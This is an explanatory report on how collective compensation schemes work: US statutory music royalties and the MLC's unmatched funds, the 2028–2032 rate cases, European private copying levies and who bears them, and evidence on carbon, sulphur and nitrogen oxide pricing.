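Congress set by statute how royalties for recordings played on internet and satellite radio are divided. SoundExchange, which collects the royalties, pays 50% to the owner of the recording, usually a label, and 45% to the featured artist. The other 5% goes to session musicians and backing singers. Radio Ink's *CRB Seeks Comments on Raised Streaming Royalties for Radio* reports a settlement under which commercial broadcasters pay $0.0028 for each online play in 2026, rising to $0.0032 by 2030. At the 2026 rate, a million plays bring in $2,800. Before SoundExchange's costs, the label gets $1,400, the featured artist $1,260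 and the other performers $140. The artist's share does not pass through the label, so the label cannot use it to recover an unpaid advance.

Songwriters have no such protection in the mechanical licence, under which a publisher usually collects the money and pays the writer according to their contract. Since 2021 the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) has collected mechanical royalties from streaming services. The services pay its running costs separately, so these costs do not reduce the royalties.

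The MLC's main problem is identifying whom to pay. It has to link each recording a service reports to a song and then to the song's owners. Before the MLC opened, the services had accumulated $424 million in royalties that they could not match, according to Billboard's *The MLC Receives Over $424M in Unmatched 'Black Box' Streaming Royalties*. The MLC has since paid out more than half of it.

The MLC's own collections have produced a new backlog. Its *2025 Annual Royalty Recap* (2026) puts the undistributed total at about $614.9 million in February 2026. The MLC had not matched $328.2 million of that to any song in its database, and the rest is unclaimed royalties and money held for other reasons. By comparison, the MLC has distributed nearly $4 billion in all and reports an overall match rate of almost 92%. It also keeps trying to match old plays, and its *May 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap*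 (2026) reports that this released another $7.6 million in one month.

The law requires the MLC to distribute the remainder eventually. The MLC (2026) plans to start in early 2027, paying out one month of old royalties at a time, beginning with January 2021. For each service and type of subscription, it will divide the money, with interest, in proportion to the royalties it has already paid out. A publisher that received 20% of the identified royalties will get 20% of the unidentified ones. Publishers must pass at least half of the money to their songwriters.

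This rule clears the backlog but does not compensate the people whose songs earned the money. Most of the payment will go to large publishers with well-kept records, while the missing writers are likely to be independent or badly documented. Publishers also hold ten of the 14 voting seats on the MLC's board, so the companies that oversee the search gain when it fails. However, they would gain only their market share of any leftover sum, and the match rate doesn't suggest that the MLC has stopped looking. In June 2026 the Register of Copyrights completed the first review of the MLC's performance, and Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation* reported that the MLC would keep its role.

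The MLC manages all this with a database of more than 50 million songs and monthly reports on what people played. A fund for AI training would start without a comparable database or usage reports.

Dividing cable royalties can take years even when most claimants are well known. Film studios, sports leagues, broadcasters and others share a single pool, and the Board decides each group's percentage if they cannot agree. Owners received the first payments from the 1978 cable pool in May 1981. Law360's *DC Circ. Says Copyright Board Must Explain Allocations* reported that in September 2026 the D.C. Circuit threw out the Board's division of the money for 2014 to 2017. Owners can receive part of the money while they wait if they agree to return any excess.

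### Private deals around the rate

The parties can still make their own contracts, and record companies often use their bargaining power to require artists who write their own songs to accept 75% of the statutory rate on CDs and vinyl. In 2027, that would be 10.2 cents instead of 13.6 cents. The statutory rate limits what other writers can charge but does not guarantee that amount to a singer signing a first contract.

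Kristelia García's *Penalty Default Licenses* (2014) examines a deal that went in the owner's favour. American law gives labels and performers no royalty when an AM or FM station plays a recording, but in 2012 Clear Channel, then the country's largest radio company, agreed to pay the independent label Big Machine for broadcast plays. In return, Clear Channel's online stations would pay a share of revenue instead of the statutory rate for each play. García argues that uncertainty about the statutory licence can push parties towards a bargain that suits them both better, which would be at least one benefit of a slow and unpredictable board.

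Under such deals, however, the statutory split between label and performers does not apply, so the label collects everything and pays the artist whatever the artist's contract requires. A deal can also affect the statutory rate for everyone else. In its 2015 webcasting decision, the Board used a contract between Pandora and Merlin, which represents independent labels, as a benchmark. Companies that expect another rate case therefore have a reason to avoid private terms that could be used against them.

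Private contracts for songs are still rare. In the month covered by the MLC's May 2026 recap, voluntary licences accounted for about $1.5 million of royalties, while the MLC collected $75.7 million under the statutory licence.

### The rates for 2028 to 2032

In January 2026 the Copyright Royalty Board opened cases on song royalties, satellite radio and public broadcasting for the next five-year period. The Board's *Case information* lists 13 participants in the song case, Phonorecords V, including five technology companies, the publishers, the labels and Johnson. Global Music Rights, which licenses public performances of songs, withdrew nine days after the streaming services asked the judges to exclude it.

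The parties to the streaming dispute filed their proposals in October, and Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026) sets them out. The table applies the headline rates to a $12 monthly subscription. Each amount covers both the mechanical royalty and the separate public performance royalty.

| | Headline rate | Royalty on a $12 subscription |
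|---|---|---|
| Current rate, 2026 | 15.3% | $1.84 |
| Spotify, Apple, Google and Pandora | 15.35% | $1.84 |
| Amazon | 13.4% | $1.61 |
| Publishers and songwriters | 20% | $2.40 |

The publishers want the highest of four amounts: 20% of revenue, 40% of what the labels receive, $2.40 per subscriber, or $0.004 per play. If the labels receive half of the $12, the first three amounts are equal, and the fourth exceeds them once a subscriber plays more than 600 songs a month.

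For the current period, the publishers asked for 20% in 2021, while Spotify and Pandora proposed 10.5%. They settled in August 2022 on a rate that rises from 15.1% to 15.35%, close to the midpoint of the two bids. It is also close to the 15.1% that the judges had chosen in Phonorecords III the previous month, and that ruling probably influenced the settlement more than a habit of splitting the difference. Spotify, Google and Pandora, which had appealed against the 15.1% rate, now want to keep a slightly higher one.

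The hardest argument may again be over bundles. Spotify added audiobooks to its standard subscription in late 2023 and began paying the lower royalty for bundles in 2024. The publishers now want the bundle rule changed. Unless the parties settle, the judges must decide by mid-December 2027.

The rate for CDs, vinyl and downloads is closer to being settled. In June 2026 the labels and the main publisher and songwriter groups filed NMPA's *Motion to Adopt Settlement of Statutory Royalty Rates and Terms* (2026), which would keep the present rate and its inflation adjustments until 2032. Johnson, the Songwriters Guild of America and two other participants declined to join. The Copyright Royalty Board (2026) published the proposal for comment in July. The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for artists' rights, has printed objections that the settlement adjusts the 12-cent base for inflation without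 any review of whether 12 cents was the right figure.

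## The accounts of private copying levies

A royalty board can price each play of a song because streaming services and radio stations report what they play, but nobody reports what people copy at home. In the early 1960s the German music society GEMA asked the courts to make tape recorder manufacturers collect their buyers' names so that it could find out who was copying. The Federal Supreme Court refused because this would have violated the buyers' privacy. *Copyright Levies* (Poort 2013) traces today's private copying levies to that ruling. In 1965 Germany became the first country to put a levy on the recorders instead.

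### Who sets the tariff and who pays it

The idea has since spread to most of Europe and a few countries elsewhere. The law lets people copy music, films or books for their own use, and whoever makes or imports a phone, disk or copier pays a sum on each one sold. In principle the person who makes the copy should pay, but Poort and Quintais (2013) explain in *The Levy Runs Dry* that it would be impractical to find all those people and collect a tiny sum from each. Importers are easy to find and can add the charge to their prices. A collecting society receives the money and shares it out without checking what any particular person copied.

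Countries set the tariff in different ways. German law fixed it until 2008, and since then manufacturers have negotiated it with ZPÜ, a body that the collecting societies run jointly. In France a commission votes on it. The organisations that receive the money appoint half the members, and manufacturers and consumers appoint a quarter each. In Canada a tribunal sets it, while Norway instead compensates rightsholders out of general taxation.

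Kretschmer (2011), in *Private Copying and Fair Compensation*, a study for the British government's Intellectual Property Office, found that tariffs varied arbitrarily. The same Hewlett-Packard laser printer carried a levy of €56.54 in Belgium, €40 in Germany, €10 in Spain and nothing in France. Tariffs still differed in the early 2020s, when France charged €14 on a new smartphone with at least 64 GB of storage, Germany charged €6.25 and Britain had no levy. Revenue per person also varies. By Poort's figures, France and Germany each collected almost €3 a person in 2010, while the Netherlands collected €0.65.

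State compensation is simpler to run than a levy, but a government can cut it in a single budget. Finland halved its annual payment to €5.5 million in 2024, about €1 a person, according to the *Global Collections Report* from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies. Governments can also cut levies. In 2024 Paraguay halved the charge on certain imported devices, then restored it after rightsholders objected.

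### Compensation for harm

Under a 2001 directive, EU countries may allow private copying only if rightsholders receive "fair compensation." In 2010, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the Spanish collecting society SGAE had demanded levies from Padawan, a company that sold blank disks and MP3 players. The Court held that compensation must reflect the harm authors suffer because the law permits private copying, and that countries cannot charge the levy on equipment that businesses buy for purposes other than private copying.

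Kretschmer points out that the legal idea of harm is circular here. A court would normally measure harm by the licence fee the owner missed, but once the law permits a copy, there is no fee to miss. Economists would instead count lost sales, which are far fewer than copies. A survey for the Canadian tribunal found that the average portable player in 2006–07 held 497 songs, of which 96% were copies. Poort estimates that filling a 32 GB player with purchased songs would have cost a few thousand euros, so most copies on such players cannot have replaced a purchase.

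The owner may also have been paid for the copy already. Suppose a listener would pay €12 for an album she can play only at home, and €15 for one she can also copy for the car. If the label charges €15, the price already covers the copy, which economists call indirect appropriation, and a levy makes her pay twice. Stan Liebowitz found in 1985 that photocopying had not harmed journal publishers, who could charge libraries more because readers valued the copies. Poort and Quintais conclude that most kinds of private copying do negligible harm. Poort is less sure about copies for family and friends, because a label can't charge more to buyers who share more.

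Pirated downloads are more likely to cause harm, because a label cannot charge the first uploader for a million copies. In 2014, however, the Court ruled that levies cannot compensate for copies from unlawful sources, which excludes the copying with the strongest case for compensation.

Poort also argues that a strict reading of the Padawan ruling could leave rightsholders with nothing. People copy at home whether or not the law lets them, so a law that permits it causes little of the harm. When Poort reviewed the research in 2013, nobody had measured the net effect of private copying on profits. The surveys used to set the tariffs counted copies and asked people what they would otherwise have bought.

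The Court narrowed the scheme again in April 2026, in a dispute between computer makers, including HP and Dell, and Dutch collecting bodies. It ruled that a song or film saved for offline use in a streaming app is not a private copy, because the service controls the file. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Streaming Without Copying*, the same reasoning could exempt recordings on television set-top boxes, which some countries still charge for.

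The harm test also limits who can receive the money. In 2004 Reprobel, the Belgian society for photocopying, demanded €49.20 from HP for each multifunction printer it sold. Belgian law gave half of such payments to publishers. The EU Court ruled in 2015 that this was unlawful because the 2001 directive gives publishers no reproduction right of their own. Countries could give publishers part of the authors' compensation only if publishers had to pass at least some of the benefit on to the authors. Record labels and film producers have their own rights under the directive, so the ruling did not affect them. Germany's highest civil court followed the ruling in 2016, and the writers' society VG Wort had to reclaim money from publishers. However, the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets each country grant publishers a share again.

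### What the levies raise

Levies in the EU brought in €173 million in 2001 and €568 million in 2004. Revenue stayed above €500 million until 2008 and fell to €415 million in 2009, as blank disks disappeared from shops and manufacturers contested levies on newer products. Kretschmer attributes the rise between 2001 and 2004 to the 2001 directive. The ten countries that joined the EU in 2004 would have added only about €20 million, based on Kretschmer's figures for revenue per head.

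Annual levy totals are a poor guide to how much people copy, because much of the money arrives only when a dispute ends. In 2010 the EU total jumped to €648 million, and German revenue per head rose from €1.50 to €2.97, although copying in Germany surely did not double. That year, collecting societies in nine countries were claiming about €192 million on mobile phones, and manufacturers were contesting all of it.

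Worldwide figures come from the organisations that receive the levies. According to CISAC's *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying* (2026), levies raised €1.06 billion in 2024. CISAC's *New Private Copying Global Study shows potential for better remuneration of rightsholders* (2020) put the 2018 total at €1.046 billion. Revenue appears to have grown by about 1% in six years.

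However, the 2026 edition is the first to include the copying of text and images, and CISAC does not specify whether the €1.06 billion includes levies for it. If it does, revenue from music and film has probably fallen. On the lists in CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026), the number of countries with working systems also rose from 44 in the 2020 edition to 51, mostly because of Africa. Consumer prices in the euro area rose by about 22% between 2018 and 2024, so even if the totals are comparable, their real value fell by about a sixth. CISAC acknowledges a fall in real terms.

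*Private Copying Global Study 2020* (Wijminga, Margerard and colleagues, 2020) describes how the societies compiled the earlier edition. They sent questionnaires to the bodies that collect the levies and checked the answers against previous surveys. Europe accounted for €1,019 million of the 2018 total. The totals are probably about right, because societies have little reason to misstate sums that also appear in their annual accounts. Their commentary is more partisan. CISAC compares the cost of levies to a cup of coffee, estimating it at €3.19 a year for each member of a family of four with many devices and €1.14 for each member of an elderly couple with few.

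### Prices in the shops

Whether buyers bear even that much depends on how much of the levy sellers add to their prices. Kretschmer recorded the lowest online prices of printers, iPods and tablets in 20 countries in April 2011, then compared them with each country's levy and value added tax (VAT). He concluded that competition forced printer makers to absorb the levy, while Apple could pass its taxes on to customers. Levies did not seem to delay new products. The first iPad went on sale on the same day in Germany, France, Italy and Britain, although a levy could apply to it in all of them except Britain.

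The evidence that firms absorbed printer levies is fairly good for one model. An HP Officejet cost €68 in Germany, where the levy was €12, and also €68 in Britain, where there was none. Some firm in the German supply chain was presumably giving up the €12. The evidence is less convincing for the laser printer with the €56.54 Belgian levy. It cost €131 in Belgium and €144 in Britain, so after VAT and the levy the sellers would have kept €52 in Belgium, against €120 in Britain. More likely, the Belgian price did not include the full levy, since HP was then fighting Reprobel in court over charges of this kind.

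Kretschmer found a correlation of 0.84 between the iPod's retail price and the total of VAT and levy, compared with 0.29 for the Officejet. But VAT is a percentage of the price, so it rises with the price whatever the levy is.

Most of the pattern disappears once VAT is removed. In Kretschmer's data, excluding Scandinavia, where people pay more for such devices, the 64 GB iPod cost an average of €288 before VAT in the seven EU countries that charged a levy on it and €286 in the five that did not. The average levy was about €7. Prices ranged from €238 in Latvia to €340 in Luxembourg, so a sample of twelve countries cannot show who bore a €7 levy, although the €2 gap between the averages might suggest that Apple absorbed most of it.

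Belgium requires shops to show the levy separately. One of Kretschmer's suggestions is to do this more widely and to state what copying the payment allows, which would at least let buyers see the charge.

### Two studies for two clients

In 2006 the European Commission drafted a recommendation that would have encouraged owners to license copies individually and perhaps phase out levies. It never adopted the draft, reportedly because France objected that collecting societies would lose income and cultural projects would lose subsidies. Talks between the two sides began in 2008, and the technology companies walked out in January 2010. Both sides then paid economists to study the question.

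*Is there a case for copyright levies?* (2011), which the consultancy Oxera wrote for Nokia, estimated that abolishing levies would make the EU better off by €975 million to €1,880 million a year. Nokia had a large stake in the outcome, since Kretschmer estimated that it might owe nearly €20 million in Germany for the smartphones it sold in 2010 alone. Oxera's model assumed that manufacturers pass on 75% of the levy and that digital music grows by 50% to 100%. Consumers, manufacturers, performers and record labels gained in all three scenarios. Songwriters lost €16 million in the most cautious one and gained in the others.

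Almost all of this gain depends on the growth in music sales that Oxera assumed. In the cautious scenario, cheaper devices are worth €375 million to buyers and €166 million to manufacturers. The total, €541 million, is close to the half a billion euros that societies were collecting, because abolishing a levy mostly returns the money to the people who were paying it. But Oxera deducts only €174 million for the songwriters, performers and labels who lose that income. The other €350 million or so was presumably going to film producers, writers, cultural funds and administrators, and Oxera does not deduct their losses. Deducting them would leave little of the gain except €609 million from additional music sales. Most of Europe kept its levies, and streaming still became the main source of income from recorded music.

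Six rightsholder organisations, including associations of collecting societies and record labels, hired Compass Lexecon to reply. According to Standeford (2012), *EU Copyright Levy Debate Rekindled; UK Needs Better Licensing, Study Finds*, the firm found that rightsholders would lose from abolition, while manufacturers might gain at first but could lose later if there was less new music to play on their devices. It called the effect on consumers "ambiguous," since they might get cheaper devices and then less good content. IMPALA, the association of independent music companies and one of the firm's clients, was less cautious in its press release *Private Copying Remuneration* (2012), which said that consumers "would be worse off in the long term."

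Each side also cited a correlation. Oxera found that music sales grew faster in countries where levies were small relative to music sales, but sales growth itself lowers that ratio. Compass Lexecon found more content creation where levies were higher, using data from 19 EU countries for 2000–2009. Rich countries can easily have both high levies and large music industries, so this does not show that levies caused the extra music.

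Kretschmer reviewed Oxera's study and several earlier ones, and wrote that many of them bear out the adage "he who pays the piper calls the tune," though several contained data that others could check. Neither side commissioned Poort and Quintais's 2013 article, which concluded that the case for levies as compensation for harm was gradually weakening. Poort was hardly an opponent of levies, since he later did the economic analysis for the societies' own 2020 survey.

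Oxera was probably right that levies have little effect on how much music people write. It estimated that only 0.02% of songwriters would stop if levies ended, and individual songwriters' accounts also suggest that the sums are too small to matter. Compass Lexecon was right that abolition would not benefit everyone, because someone would lose the income. Neither study shows that levies cause large gains or losses for society as a whole.

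The Commission promised legislation for 2012 and appointed António Vitorino to mediate the dispute. He reported in January 2013, but no reform followed, and tariffs are still set nationally. A 2003 study for the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law had already discussed the end of levies.

### One euro from the shop to the songwriter

The table shows how three countries' rules divide one euro of levy on music copying. The shares come from Kretschmer's data for 2009. The 10% for running costs is an assumption, based on what Peukert found for large European societies. The last row also assumes that a music publisher takes half of the songwriter's share, although contracts vary and some songwriters have no publisher.

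| Cents from one euro | France | Netherlands | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs (assumed) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cultural and social funds | 25 | 0 | 33 |
| Performers and record labels | 32.5 | 54 | 38 |
| Songwriters and music publishers | 32.5 | 36 | 19 |
| Songwriter's own part, if the publisher takes half | 16 | 18 | 9.5 |

The biggest difference between these countries is the cultural deduction. According to CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026), more than 20 countries have laws that direct part of the money to social and cultural purposes such as pensions for artists, education and festivals. The French share came to just under €50 million in 2010 and helped pay for nearly 5,000 events. Some of that money reaches musicians as fees or grants, but the fund chooses who gets it, and the people whose work was copied may get none. The funds also give festivals and theatres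 an interest in keeping the levy, which helps explain why France defended it in 2006.

The societies have no record of home copying, so they must divide the rest by some other measure. According to GEMA's *Statutory remuneration rights*, the society pays its members their share as supplements. A supplement proportional to a member's other royalties would favour people whose songs already earn a lot, much as the American collective's market-share rule favours publishers with well-kept records.

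Levy payments are small even for successful writers. YOUNISON, an artists' lobby group, collected the 2009 statements of six members of SABAM, the Belgian music society. One member had sold 185,000 albums and received €65 in levies, out of €14,350 in total royalties. Levies made up 4% of SABAM's revenue but at most 0.65% of each of the six members' royalties. YOUNISON chose the six, and all had sold tens of thousands of albums or more, so they may not be typical. Their statements do not show where the rest of the 4% went.

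The worldwide average is also low. Authors' societies received €367 million of the 2018 total, and CISAC then represented more than four million creators, so the average was about €90 each before deducting running costs and publishers' shares. A levy on AI developers would have to raise much more per creator to pay for the writing of a new book.

Some of the money never reaches its owners. EU rules give a collecting society three years, from the end of the year in which it collected the money, to find them. After that, the society's members, all of whom it has already found, can decide at their general meeting how to use the money. Authors from countries without a levy can also lose out, because some countries pay foreign authors only if those authors' home countries would pay theirs.

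## Statistical studies of pollution pricing

A power station can measure its emissions with a meter on its chimney, whereas collecting societies have to guess how much people copy at home. Governments can therefore charge for pollution by the tonne, and economists can check whether emissions fell afterwards. Most of the evidence concerns pollution taxes, which set the price of a tonne directly, and cap and trade, under which the government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets firms trade them. The price under cap and trade depends on how scarce the permits are. Weitzman analysed this choice between setting prices and setting quantities.

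### Separating a price from other causes

In 1990 Congress created a cap-and-trade market for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Power stations' emissions fell 36% between 1990 and 2004, although coal-fired generation rose 25%. But *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) attributes about a third of the early reductions to cheaper rail freight. Congress had freed freight rates from federal control by 1980, and the cost of hauling low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest then fell by more than half. Many power stations switched to this coal to save money, and their emissions were falling well before the market opened in 1995.

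Researchers usually deal with this problem by finding a comparison group, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose emissions fall from 100 to 80 in states with a carbon price and from 100 to 90 in similar states without one. Emissions in the first group would have fallen to roughly 90 anyway, so the price cut them by about 11%. The method gives the wrong answer if something else affects the two groups differently. For example, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations in north-eastern American states, started just as shale gas was becoming cheap. If gas replaced more coal there than elsewhere, estimates of the carbon price's effect will include some of the shale boom's effect.

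Sometimes no single place is similar enough to serve as a comparison. To study Sweden's 1991 carbon tax, Julius Andersson built a "synthetic" Sweden from other countries, mainly Denmark, Belgium and New Zealand, weighted so that the mix's transport emissions matched Sweden's before the tax. Afterwards, Sweden's transport emissions were about 11% below those of the mix. Andersson attributed a 6.3% reduction to the carbon tax and the rest to value added tax, which Sweden had extended to fuel at about the same time. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, also gives the 6.3% figure, which is the average reduction across the years studied rather than a fall repeated every year.

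A meta-analysis pools many such studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. It can also test for publication bias, which arises when journals prefer papers that find an effect, so studies that find none are less likely to be published.

### Carbon prices

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) is the largest meta-analysis of carbon pricing. They searched 16,748 articles and kept 80, which contained 483 estimates for 21 schemes. On average, emissions were 10.4% lower than they would have been without a carbon price. The estimate was 13.1% for China's eight regional pilot markets, 7.3% for the EU's emissions trading system and 5.4% for British Columbia's carbon tax. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average to 6.8%.

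The research institute behind the study issued a press release headed "Carbon pricing works." Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) replied in *The Power of Carbon Pricing* that the evidence is too weak to support that claim. Their main objection is that the estimates have low statistical power, meaning a low probability of detecting a real effect. Half the schemes charged $12 a tonne or less, and the effect of such a low price is hard to distinguish from the effects of recessions, fuel prices and other policies. If the true reduction is 5.2%, half the original study's average, the typical estimate has only about a 10% chance of detecting it. The studies that do detect it will mostly be those that overstated it by chance.

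Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues removed weak designs in one test and underpowered estimates in another. Piseddu and colleagues removed both at once and judged each scheme's studies by whether they could detect that scheme's own average effect. This left 91 estimates, and the number of schemes with a demonstrated reduction fell from 17 to nine. Eight of the nine are the Chinese pilots, which they treat as one group, and the ninth is RGGI.

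This test is also biased towards schemes with large estimates, because large effects are easier to detect. The Chinese pilots and RGGI both have above-average estimates. The EU system could be reducing emissions modestly and still fail. Piseddu and colleagues accept that the same noise prevents anyone from concluding that carbon prices do nothing. The average reduction is probably real and closer to 7% than to 10%, but the studies cannot provide a reliable figure for most individual schemes.

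These studies are even less help to an official who has to choose a rate. Across schemes, higher prices were not associated with larger reductions in emissions. China's pilot schemes charged less than $8 a tonne and apparently achieved larger reductions than the EU did at $20, perhaps because China had cheaper ways to cut emissions. Only nine studies estimated how emissions respond to the level of a carbon price. The better evidence comes from ordinary fuel prices, where a 1% rise reduces fuel consumption by between 0.31% and 0.85% in the long run.

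Long-term studies of single countries find larger effects. Martinsson, Strömberg and colleagues (2023) followed Swedish manufacturers for 26 years and calculated that their emissions in 2015 would have been roughly 30% higher without carbon pricing. Firms with tight finances or expensive options for cutting emissions responded less. *What makes climate change mitigation policies work*, an OECD meta-analysis of 336 estimates, also found that the measured effect of carbon taxes grows over time. But it found regulation about as effective as pricing, so the case for pricing depends largely on its lower cost.

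### Sulphur dioxide

The sulphur dioxide market is the usual evidence that pricing pollution is cheaper than dictating how each plant should cut its emissions. Estimates of the saving range from 15% to 90%, partly because researchers compare the market with different rules. Cheap rail freight for low-sulphur coal would have reduced the cost of some of those rules too, so crediting the market with all of the savings from cheap freight overstates its benefit. But a rule requiring every plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust, would have given plants no reason to switch to low-sulphur coal.

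Compliance was almost complete. Plants monitored their emissions continuously and faced a fine of $2,000 for each ton not covered by a permit, several times what a permit usually cost.

The price, however, was much too low to match the damage. Congress had set the cap with forests and lakes in mind. Later research showed that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide kill people, and better health turned out to account for more than 95% of the programme's benefits. Schmalensee and Stavins put those benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Even the lower benefit figure, divided by the full 10 million tons that Congress wanted to cut, comes to about $5,900 for each ton avoided. A permit cost $273 at the government's 2004 auction. Power stations therefore had no reason to make cuts costing $1,000 a ton that would have prevented several times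 as much harm.

Lobbying does not explain most of this gap, because nobody had good estimates of the health damage in 1990. But the law fixed the cap and gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) no power to tighten it when the evidence changed. In 2005 the agency issued a rule to tighten it under another part of the Clean Air Act. Several states and utilities sued, and in 2008 a federal court struck the rule down because the Act requires each state to prevent pollution that harms its neighbours, which unlimited trading between states could not ensure. Permit prices fell from $315 to $115 on the day of the ruling. By 2012, after the agency had replaced most of the trading with limits for each state, a permit cost 56 cents.

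The court's objection also points to a weakness in charging by the ton. A ton of sulphur dioxide released upwind of a city does more harm than a ton released over the sea, but each ton required one permit.

### Sweden's refunded charge

Since 1992, Sweden has charged large boilers and furnaces for every kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emit. It returns almost all the money to the plants that paid it, in proportion to the energy each produces. Naturvårdsverket's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), the Swedish environmental agency's annual account of the charge, gives a rate of 50 kronor a kilogram for 2024 and a refund of 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour.

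Suppose two plants each produce 100,000 megawatt-hours. The dirtier one emits 30,000 kilograms, so it pays 1.5 million kronor, gets back 861,000 and loses 639,000. The cleaner one emits 10,000 kilograms, so it pays 500,000 kronor, gets back the same 861,000 and gains 361,000. Either plant saves almost 50 kronor by emitting one kilogram less, because its own payment is a tiny part of the pool that funds the refunds. In general, the saving per kilogram is t(1 − s), where t is the charge and s is the plant's share of all the energy produced. No owner's share has ever exceeded 12%, so even the largest kept at least 88% of the incentive.

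Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010), in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*, found that emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in the first three years and by half between 1992 and 2007. About a third of the early cuts cost little or nothing. Engineers made these cuts by adjusting combustion, which they could do once the law required them to measure emissions continuously, so measurement itself seems to have produced some of the reduction.

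The charge covers every large plant in the industries concerned, so there is no proper control group. Pollution from industrial processes, which the charge does not cover, is a rough substitute. According to Naturvårdsverket, industry's emissions from combustion have halved since 1990, while process emissions have fallen by about 18%. Most process emissions come from pulp mills' recovery boilers, which may be harder to clean, so the gap may somewhat overstate the charge's effect.

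Chemical and food plants also responded less than the theory predicts. If they had minimised their costs, they would have emitted about 100 kilograms per gigawatt-hour by 1996, but they averaged 235. Energy companies, many of them publicly owned, cut emissions slightly more than was profitable. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that food and chemical firms had more pressing concerns than reducing their boilers' emissions.

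Progress has since stalled, and emissions per unit of energy were slightly higher in 2024 than in 2015. The government has raised the charge only once, from 40 kronor to 50 in 2008. Consumer prices have risen by nearly 80% since the charge began in 1992, so it is now worth about 30% less. Naturvårdsverket concluded in its account for 2021 that the charge, as designed, gave many firms too little incentive to cut emissions further.

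### What pollution charges cost to run

In 2024, plants owed 573 million kronor under the Swedish charge, and administration cost the agency 11 million, or 1.9%. Large European collecting societies spend about 10%. The agency has a much easier job because it oversees only 288 sites and can calculate each refund from two numbers that the site reports. The plants bear most of the cost of running the scheme. In the early years, monitoring cost each plant 140,000 to 193,000 kronor a year and made up about 20% of the scheme's total cost, including pollution controls. The law exempts small plants because of this expense.

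Carbon is cheaper to monitor because officials can calculate emissions from the fuel a firm burns. Joas and Flachsland (2014), in *The (Ir)relevance of Transaction Costs in Climate Policy Instrument Choice*, estimated that climate policies in Germany cost firms and government 6 to 18 euro cents per regulated tonne in 2011, when an EU permit cost about €10. A tax on fuel suppliers is cheaper still. In 2012 the Swedish tax agency collected the carbon tax from 223 companies that made, imported or stored fuel, while the EU market covered 853 Swedish installations, each of which had to pay an independent verifier. Swedish firms subject to both spent less on monitoring for the tax than for the EU market. For some small firms, monitoring was expensive compared with the price of the emissions.

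Trading adds costs that a tax avoids. *Emissions trading with transaction costs* found that 30% of firms in the EU market, responsible for 10% of its emissions, complied between 2008 and 2012 without buying or selling a permit. Some of them probably had spare permits that they never sold.

### Free permits and low rates

At first, EU governments gave power companies nearly all their permits free. Suppose a permit costs €20 and a gas-fired station emits 0.4 tonnes for each megawatt-hour. Each megawatt-hour then uses up permits that the owner could have sold for €8, so the owner will run the station only if the price of electricity covers that €8 as well as the fuel. When gas sets the market price, customers pay the extra €8 on every megawatt-hour, even though the companies got their permits free. Nuclear stations also receive the €8, although they need no permits.

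Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands were recovering 60% to 100% of the permits' value through higher prices. Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant later found almost complete pass-through in Spain. The consultancy Point Carbon, in a 2008 report for the environmental group WWF, predicted windfall profits of €23 billion to €71 billion in five countries between 2008 and 2012. Permit prices then collapsed in the recession, so actual profits were probably nearer the bottom of that range or below it. Since 2013 most power companies in the EU have had to buy their permits at auction.

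American power companies also got sulphur permits free, but with a different result. In the 1990s state regulators still set most electricity prices according to what the utility had spent, so Congress could expect customers to benefit from the free permits. Free permits can therefore enrich a company or its customers, depending on how the company's prices are set.

Industries have also obtained low rates and exemptions. Swedish manufacturers paid an average carbon tax of about €11 a tonne between 1990 and 2004, because the government gave discounts to sectors facing foreign competition. The nitrogen oxide charge exempts cement works, refineries and blast furnaces. NL Times' *Industrial CO₂ tax brings in money for Dutch state* (2026) reports that the Netherlands exempted 39.4 million of the 41.1 million tonnes that its industrial carbon levy covered in 2025. Companies will pay between €37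 million and €97 million, or €0.90 to €2.36 for each tonne they emitted. By comparison, the EPA estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about $190 of damage.

The usual defence of such concessions is that the scheme would not exist without them, and for the sulphur market this is a good defence. Schmalensee and Stavins point out that utilities would have strongly opposed an auction, and that giving permits away did not weaken the cap, because each company still gained by selling any permit it did not need. The law passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11. In Sweden, the refund made it politically possible to set a charge of about $5,500 a ton. Frederiksson and Sterner (2005), in *The political economy of refunded emissions payment*, add that cleaner firms may lobby for a higher rate, since they receive more than they pay. Such lobbying has not kept the Swedish charge in line with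 inflation, perhaps partly because only 113 production units gained from the scheme in 2024, while 302 paid in.

Concessions do not guarantee that a scheme will pass or last. In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill for a carbon market that would have given away most of its permits at first, and the Senate never voted on it. The Dutch government plans to scrap its carbon levy because of concerns about competitiveness, even though companies pay for only about 4% of their emissions.

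### Where the money goes

| Scheme | Who received the money or the permits |
|---|---|
| US sulphur dioxide market | Power companies, as free permits |
| EU carbon market, power stations | Power companies until 2012, then mostly national treasuries |
| Swedish nitrogen oxide charge | The plants that paid it |
| Canada's consumer carbon charge, 2019–2025 | Mostly households, through rebates |
| Japan's sulphur levy, from 1974 | Patients with lung disease in polluted areas |

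Only the Japanese scheme was designed to pay the people whom the pollution had made ill. The Canadian rebates were meant to offset the higher price of fuel, and they depended on where a family lived and how many people were in it. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* notes that carbon prices in wealthy countries tend to take a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones unless the government returns some of the revenue.

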